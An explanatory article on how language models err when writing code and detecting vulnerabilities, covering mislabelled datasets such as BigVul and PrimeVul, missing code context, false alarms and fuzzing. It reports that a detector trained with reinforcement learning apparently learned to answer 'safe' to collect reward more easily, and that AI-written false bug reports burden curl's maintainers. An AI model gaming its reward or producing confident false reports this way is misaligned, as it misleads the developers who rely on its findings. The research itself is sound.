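Errors in generated code are easier to detect than factual errors, even when the model is completely confident. Someone has to check a false birthday against a reliable source, but a call to `remove_blobs` fails as soon as it runs. A registry lookup can expose an invented package, and a compiler, which translates a program before it runs, can reject many missing functions and parameters. Tests can expose code that runs but gives the wrong result.

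Coding agents can run such checks themselves, read the error messages and try again. Majdoub and colleagues built a system of this kind that identifies the libraries a task needs, retrieves their current documentation, writes the program, and then checks the imports and tries to correct any errors. In tests on 300 tasks with five models, including GPT-5, it reduced library-related errors by 38 to 55% and increased the share of correct programs by up to 16%. But access to information alone may not be enough, since web search helped only one of two leading models in HalluHard's programming conversations.

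*PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names while the model is still writing them and aims to eliminate invented ones entirely. However, Spracklen and colleagues point out that a package is not safe just because its name is in a registry, since an attacker may already have registered that name.

### Mistakes that pass the checks

A program can pass every check and still do the wrong thing because the request left something out. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) found that errors in generated code often conflict with what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for a script that deletes old log files but leaves out the age limit, which only the user can supply. The model may choose 30 days, write correct code and add a test confirming that the script deletes a 31-day-old file. The test passes, but a company that must keep its logs for a year would lose every log older than 30 days.

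Even when the requirements are clear, the tests may be too weak. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites research showing that HumanEval's original tests missed many subtle bugs. Tests written by the model are a particular problem because they can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. When Zhou and colleagues relied on unfiltered model-written tests to decide which tasks Qwen2.5-Coder should decline, only 24% of the refusals were right, compared with 73% for the full method. Weak tests also affect research on uncertainty. Klassert's probes were trained on programs labelled by tests, so they may have learned to treat some faulty programs as correct.

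Ordinary tests, which check only normal use, also often miss security flaws. A login page that inserts the user's input directly into a database command will work for every normal name and password, but an attacker can type part of a command and read other people's data. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* cites a 2022 study in which about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, was vulnerable in high-risk scenarios. That figure is too old to describe current models.

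A model can also write correct code that relies on an insecure version of a library. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* examines whether models choose secure versions. A model that has learned mostly from older projects may specify a version that was standard at the time but has since turned out to have a serious flaw. The package exists, the functions match and the tests pass, so the user would need to check the version against a current list of known vulnerabilities to find the flaw.

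## Vulnerability detection: mislabelled examples, missing context and false reports

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, for example by crashing it or reading private data. Ordinary tests often miss such flaws, so developers also read the code to find them, and language models can do some of that reading. Researchers usually test a model by giving it one function, a named block of code that does one job, and asking whether it contains a vulnerability. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading conferences and journals, and found that 88% framed the task this way.

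Models can report flaws that don't exist, which wastes developers' time, and miss real ones, which leaves users exposed. Some of these errors come from mislabelled training examples. Others occur because whether the function in the prompt is vulnerable depends on code outside it.

### How a security fix becomes a set of labels

Public databases list known vulnerabilities, each under a number beginning with "CVE", and many entries link to the change that fixed the flaw. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers turn these fixes into datasets. They label the old version of every function that a fix changed as vulnerable, and the new version and any unchanged functions as safe. Nobody has to read the code, so a dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of functions.

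The method assumes that a fix changes only flawed functions. Suppose `copy_name` copies a user's name into a fixed block of memory without checking that the name fits. To repair it, a developer adds a parameter for the size of the block. Another function, `load_profile`, calls `copy_name`, so it now has to pass the size. While editing the file, the developer also deletes some stray spaces in `print_help`. The automatic rule then produces these labels:

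| Function | Change in the fix | Label for the old version | Was it flawed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `copy_name` | Checks the length | Vulnerable | Yes |
| `load_profile` | Passes the size | Vulnerable | No |
| `print_help` | Loses some spaces | Vulnerable | No |

Two of the three "vulnerable" labels are false. The two versions of `print_help` do the same thing but have opposite labels, so a model can fit them only by treating stray spaces as a sign of danger. A model trained on such labels can give wrong answers with high confidence, as it can with any falsehood repeated in its training data.

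Several groups have checked the labels by hand. According to Risse and colleagues, Croft and colleagues found that at least 20% of the labels in Devign and 45.7% of those in BigVul were wrong. These are the two datasets that researchers in the survey used most. Later checks looked only at functions labelled vulnerable, and the results were worse:

| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were right, Risse and colleagues | The same, Ding and colleagues |
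|---|---|---|
| Devign | 47% | 24% |
| BigVul | 39% | 25% |
| DiverseVul | 65% | 60% |

Risse and colleagues checked 100 functions per dataset. Ding and colleagues checked 50 from Devign and took the other two figures from an earlier study. Croft and colleagues' results differ partly because they included functions labelled safe, and those labels are more often correct. They also accepted a "vulnerable" label on a function that merely called a flawed one. Ding and colleagues were stricter and rejected the label if the flaw was spread over several functions.

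Both kinds of mistake in the example are common. Of the false labels that Risse and colleagues found in BigVul, 48% were on functions that developers had changed to fit the real repair, like `load_profile`, and 31% were on functions with unrelated changes, like `print_help`. The other 21% came from changes that the dataset's builders had wrongly identified as security fixes. That error caused 54% of the false labels in Devign, because its builders had looked for fixes by searching developers' messages for security-related words.

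### PrimeVul and the fall in scores

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, by merging four earlier ones and applying two stricter labelling rules. The first rule labels a function vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function. The second requires the official description of the flaw to name the function, or to name its file if the fix changed nothing else there. The first rule would discard the fix to `copy_name`. The second would keep `copy_name` if the description mentioned it, and would leave out the other two functions. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were correct.

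The PrimeVul researchers also removed duplicates by comparing functions after deleting spaces and line breaks, and keeping one copy of each. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set had an exact copy in the training set, so a model could get them right by remembering them. Some functions appeared twice with opposite labels. After duplicates were removed, PrimeVul had 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. The researchers trained models on older code and tested them on newer code, as a developer would have to.

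Scores then collapsed. The researchers measured F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of flaws found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.3% when trained and tested on BigVul. The same trained model scored 3.1% on PrimeVul. This often-quoted drop overstates the effect of the cleaner test, because the model had learned from BigVul's labels. After training on PrimeVul, it scored 18.1% on the PrimeVul test. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers a detector's F1 even if its false-alarm rate stays the same.

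Accuracy would have hidden the problem, because PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones. A program that calls every function safe would be right 97.3% of the time, while StarCoder2 was right 97.0% of the time. Ding and colleagues therefore proposed a measure closer to what developers need, the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when it flags no more than 0.5% of safe ones. StarCoder2 missed 89.6%, so it would find about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions and raise up to 126 false alarms.

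They also tested models on pairs of functions, one flawed and the other its repaired version. A model got credit only if it classified the first as vulnerable and the second as safe. StarCoder2 did this for 2.3% of pairs and classified both versions as safe in 88.3%. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, did no better than random guessing.

Those models are now old, but *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, September 2026) used the same pairs to compare five detectors that retrieve from collections of known flaws or labelled code. The researchers ran each detector with open models of about 3 to 32 billion parameters. The best combination of detector and model got 22% of pairs right, while tossing a coin for each function would get 25%. One detector had a reported score of 34% with GPT-4o, but its best result here was 21%.

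F1 was again misleading. With one retrieval system, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.67 although it got almost no pairs right. It called nearly every function vulnerable. Because half the functions in a paired test are vulnerable, this gave it a precision of about 0.5 and a recall close to 1, which produce that F1.

Kaniewski and colleagues then tested whether better retrieval would solve the problem. They took the best system, Vul-RAG, which retrieves notes on the causes and repairs of past flaws, and added notes derived from the test examples themselves. Retrieval became nearly perfect, but the models still got only 51% of PrimeVul pairs right on average, from 13% for the weakest to 73% for the strongest. Most of them evidently had trouble applying a relevant description to the code in front of them. The test did not include the largest commercial models, which may do much better.

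Nearly all this evidence concerns C and C++. PrimeVul covers only those languages, and the functions that Risse and colleagues examined were mostly in C. Many flaws in such code are memory errors, like the one in `copy_name`, and languages such as Python and Java largely prevent these errors. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that Go, TypeScript and Rust still lack large, high-quality datasets. The paper's 7-billion-parameter detector reached an F1 of 0.87 on Java without training on any Java examples, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. But the Java test examples came from Juliet, an artificial test suite, and real Java projects could be harder.

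### A repair that looks unsafe on its own

Retrieved notes about past flaws can help a model detect a type of flaw it has not learned about. But they can't show what another function in the same program does, and sometimes whether the code is vulnerable depends on that function.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, give a documented case, CVE-2017-7875. A function assembled a long message from pieces and kept its total length in a variable that could count only to 65,535. With a longer message the count wrapped around, so the program reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The official repair used a variable with a far larger range. These two lines are in both versions:

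```c
message = (char *) erealloc(message, len + 1);
strcat(message, buff);
```

The first line requests more memory, and the second adds the next piece of text. C's standard `realloc` function returns NULL, an empty value, if no memory is available. If `erealloc` did the same, the second line would try to write to an invalid address. But `erealloc` is defined elsewhere in this program, and it prints an error and ends the program if the request fails. The second line therefore never runs with a NULL value.

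Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o the repaired function without the definition of `erealloc`. The model reported a vulnerability, reasoning that the call to `erealloc` might return NULL. That was wrong for this program, but nothing in the prompt ruled it out. A human expert shown only those lines would also have had to guess or ask to see `erealloc`.

### Whether anyone can judge a single function

To find out how common such cases are, Risse and colleagues examined the 151 functions in their sample that were actually vulnerable. Two security researchers separately judged whether each flaw could be identified from the function alone, and they agreed on 98% of the functions. After resolving their disagreements, they concluded that none of the flaws could be identified without outside information.

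Across the datasets, 43 to 52% of the flaws depended on what another function did, and another 40 to 47% depended on the values that other code passed in. For example, one function divides the size of some data by the number of pieces to split it into. It crashes if that number is zero, but whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function. The rest depended on definitions elsewhere in the program or on the computer where it ran.

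The researchers also tried to invent reasonable surrounding programs in which 90 functions labelled safe would each cause a vulnerability, and succeeded for 82. This shows only that a dangerous setting is possible for those functions. A reviewer who knows how programmers normally use such code could still make a good guess about whether a function is safe.

The result for vulnerable functions is stronger, but it also depends on the standard of proof. When a check could have gone either in a function or in the code that called it, Risse and colleagues counted the called function as the vulnerable one, which increases the number of flaws that depend on outside code. The dataset's labels are meant to record whether the program had an exploitable flaw. A developer might reasonably ask for a repair without looking at the callers, on the grounds that a function should check its own inputs, but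 that is advice about good practice.

If the information needed to identify a flaw is missing, high scores need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the word counts of each function, ignoring word order. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published system, and 0.62 on Devign, compared with 0.68. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, compared with 0.48. Word counts can't show whether a length check comes before or after a copy, so the classifier must have used other patterns, such as vocabulary typical of certain projects. A high score on BigVul or Devign, both popular tests, therefore requires no understanding of the flaws, though the experiment does not prove that the published systems used the same shortcuts.

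### Supplying the surrounding code

Several newer studies give the model more of the program. Li and colleagues collected 2,000 pairs of flawed and repaired functions from 364 projects. They supplied the definitions of the functions each pair called, up to two levels deep, and the relevant data types and global variables. A function averaged about 1,600 tokens, and its surrounding code about 13,200.

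Li and colleagues also checked the models' reasons, because a yes-or-no answer can be right by accident. They had a second model compare each explanation with the official description, and counted an answer about a vulnerable function as correct only if the explanation identified the real cause. In the memory case, GPT-4o correctly called the old version vulnerable but gave the wrong reason. It flagged a line that reads 12 characters from the input, although the program always supplies at least 12. An ordinary test would have counted this as finding the flaw.

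Under these conditions, DeepSeek-R1, the best of 13 models from early 2025 or before, was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It rarely mistook the repaired version for the flawed one. When models falsely flagged repaired code, they had usually identified the repair but wrongly treated it as incomplete.

The 67% comes from a favourable setting. The researchers chose which code to include by starting from the lines involved in the known flaw, and they marked potentially relevant lines with comments. The prompt also described the type of flaw to look for. A developer searching for an unknown flaw has none of this information. The study is good evidence that missing code made earlier models look worse than they were, but it does not show that a model could have found the right code itself.

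Nie and colleagues let the model do some of that searching. For each function, their system first supplies the code along three randomly chosen routes the program can take to reach it. The model can then request any other function by name, which GPT-4o could not do with `erealloc`. In one example from the web server Nginx, the model requested two functions that reserve memory, found that the code handled their failures correctly, and concluded that there was no flaw.

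Giving a model more code does not remove every false alarm. *SECVULEVAL* (Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) describes two that GPT-4.1 produced even though the prompt contained all the information needed to avoid them. In one, it flagged a pointer as possibly NULL, although the function had checked for this a few lines before using the pointer. In the other, it flagged a possible use of memory after its release, although the function ended immediately after releasing it.

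### Whether models notice that code is missing

A model that can request code still has to realise what it needs. Ahmed and colleagues tested this as part of a larger system for C and C++, in which one step asked a model to list the outside definitions required to judge a function. They compared its list with reference answers for each kind of definition:

| Model | Other functions | Data types | Global variables | Function arguments |
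|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 41.3% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 27.3% | 20.0% | 24.2% | 2.8% |

The models usually failed to name what they needed. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers using the official fix, and a manual check found only about 83% of them correct. The near-zero figures for arguments may partly reflect a difference in naming, since the models often asked for the definition of an argument's data type instead of the argument itself. The comparison also included only functions for which the system had already decided it needed more code. It therefore measures how well models identify the missing code, but not how often they fail to notice that anything is missing.

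Nie and colleagues put the second question to models directly, giving them a function with its surrounding code and asking whether this was enough to decide if the function was vulnerable. A model that answered no had to list the functions it needed to see. The researchers asked each of three models twice about every PrimeVul example. If any model reported missing code either time, a person checked the example, and the team discarded it if the person agreed.

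They used this check only to discard examples from their data, so the detector never trained on those examples, which could have taught it to answer that more code was needed. The finished detector's prompt also still requires a final answer of "yes" or "no", which leaves no room for that response. Missing context was a frequent cause of false alarms. In one case, the detector flagged a risk that an attacker might swap a file after the program checked it but before the program opened it. The file was probably in a system directory where ordinary users can't make such a change, but the function didn't show the directory.

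According to Li and colleagues, the VulnSage benchmark accepts "not sure" as an answer. They object that this does not solve the problem of missing context, which is true because the model still lacks the code. But the option would at least separate errors in analysing the code from cases where the model detects that code is missing.

A yes-or-no format makes those two models look the same. Suppose 100 functions each depend on an unseen helper like `erealloc`, and 60 of the helpers handle failure safely. A model that recognises the gap in every case but has to choose does best by always answering "safe". It scores 60%, the same as a model that never considers the helpers and prefers "safe". On a test that pairs each flawed function with its repaired version, a model that can't see the deciding code may give both the same answer, and the grader will conclude that it can't tell them apart.

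Asking the model for a percentage would not fix this, because even with a well-calibrated 60%, a developer would not know to open the file containing the helper.

Training can make the problem worse. When Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning that gave the highest reward for identifying both the presence of a flaw and its type, their detector began to miss many more flaws. They suspect it learned to answer "safe" because that was easier than naming the right type. Models trained to abstain can fall back on abstaining in a similar way, but users can then see that the model has not given an answer, whereas they may mistake "safe" for a finding.

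Risse and colleagues point out that if nearly every flaw depends on outside code, a careful model limited to single functions would abstain on nearly every question. They suggest that a model could instead state the condition under which the function would be vulnerable. For the repaired message function, it might answer "vulnerable only if `erealloc` can return NULL", which a developer or a search tool could check in seconds.

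### False alarms and the people who check them

Over-flagging is a particular problem when a tool examines a whole project. Ahmed and colleagues checked their systems' answers on 300 functions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system found 75.6% of the vulnerable functions, but only 41.9% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. These percentages imply that it flagged about 90 vulnerable functions and 125 safe ones, or about 69% of all the safe functions. About 40% of the sample was vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would have been right nearly as often.

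In real projects, vulnerable functions are much rarer. Nie and colleagues tested detectors on five widely used programs that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had modified for a competition. One, FreeRDP, had 3,347 functions to check and two known vulnerabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 functions, and OpenAI's o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. The researchers counted a vulnerability as found if the detector flagged any function that the official repair changed. Under that rule, flagging 55% of functions at random, the share Claude flagged, would give at least an even chance of finding each vulnerability.

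The smaller specialised model raised fewer false alarms than the two commercial models across the five projects. It found about as many flaws, except in Nginx, where it missed some that involved distant parts of the program. The commercial models caught several of these even without the relevant code in the prompt, and Nie and colleagues suspect that these models had learned how Nginx works from their training data. All these models are from 2025, and newer ones may be far more selective, but even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would mean about 17 false alarms in FreeRDP.

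Someone has to check each alarm. The two researchers who reviewed 300 functions for Risse and colleagues needed more than 150 hours in total, or about 15 minutes per function for each researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 264 hours to check o3's 1,057 false alarms.

Maintainers of open-source software have the same problem when strangers send them model-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has complained publicly since January 2024 about AI-written reports of flaws that do not exist. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports, partly to discourage them. A false report can name real functions and describe a plausible failure, as GPT-4o's answer about `erealloc` did. The maintainer then has to trace the code to find the fact that makes the report wrong, even though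 the sender may have produced the report in a few seconds.

### Confirming a flaw by reproducing it

A report is much easier to trust if it includes an input that makes the program fail. The maintainer can run the program on that input and see whether it fails, without relying on the model's reasoning or stated confidence.

Fuzzers have long searched for such inputs automatically. A fuzzer runs a program on many slightly altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, the fuzzers raised no false alarms, because every failure they reported had actually occurred. But they found few of the known vulnerabilities even with 24 hours for each entry point, while the specialised model finished each project within an hour. Fuzzers also do not explain the cause of a crash.

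A tool can combine the two methods by using a model to find likely flaws and reporting only those that a test confirms. Suppose it starts with the 215 alarms from Ahmed and colleagues' evaluation, 90 of them right, and can reproduce a failure for half of the real flaws. It would send the developer 45 reports, all of real failures, and hold back the 125 false alarms and the other 45 real flaws. A project might therefore keep the unconfirmed alarms in a separate list to review when someone has time. Nie and colleagues suggest adding fuzzers to systems like theirs to reduce false alarms, and Risse and colleagues propose having models write the confirming tests.

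Nie and colleagues ran their agent on the latest versions of five popular projects, and it found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is better evidence of practical value than a benchmark score, because the model could not have learned about these flaws from published fixes.

To be convincing, a test that reproduces a flaw has to run the real program, starting where outside input enters and reaching the flaw from there. If the test instead calls one function directly with an impossible value, it may produce a crash that no user could cause. For example, a test could crash the function that divides data into pieces by asking for zero pieces, even if every caller rules out zero. Risse and colleagues note that tests of isolated functions often raise false alarms for this reason.

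Researchers can also check a repair by reproducing the crash. ARVO is a collection of flaws in open-source projects, each with an input that crashes the old version. Nie and colleagues took only examples from it in which that input crashed the old version but not the repaired one. Labels made this way avoid the mistake about `print_help`, as long as researchers also identify which function caused the failure.

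A repair can pass a test and still be incomplete. Nie and colleagues found a PrimeVul example, CVE-2016-6207, in which the version labelled as repaired was still flawed. The original code counted down in a loop that was meant to stop when the counter fell below zero, but the counter's type could not hold negative numbers. The first repair fixed only part of the problem and introduced another vulnerability, which received its own CVE number. If a detector had correctly flagged the "repaired" version, the dataset would have counted that as a false alarm.

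### Why a finding of "no flaw" is hard to trust

Fuzzers can prove that a program has a flaw by finding an input that makes it fail, but they can't prove that it has none, however many harmless inputs they try. They usually reach only part of a large program. They also depend on visible failures, so they can miss a flaw that shows one user another user's data without causing an error.

A model's report that code has no flaw is weaker evidence than a fuzzer's failure to find one, because the model may not have examined the relevant code at all. Long functions are a particular problem. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, the vulnerable functions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught had a median length of 33 lines, and those it missed had a median of 71. The system passed about 85 of the 300 functions as safe, but about 29 of these were vulnerable, so passing the check lowered a function's chance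 of being vulnerable only from 40% to 34%.

When flaws are rare, most "no flaw" answers are right even if the detector is poor. In PrimeVul's test set, 2.7% of functions are vulnerable. At the strict setting that Ding and colleagues used, a "no flaw" answer from StarCoder2 would lower the chance that a function is vulnerable only to 2.4%. A developer would learn more from a list of the functions the model had read, the assumptions it had made about the others and the inputs it had tried, because a person or another tool can check each item.
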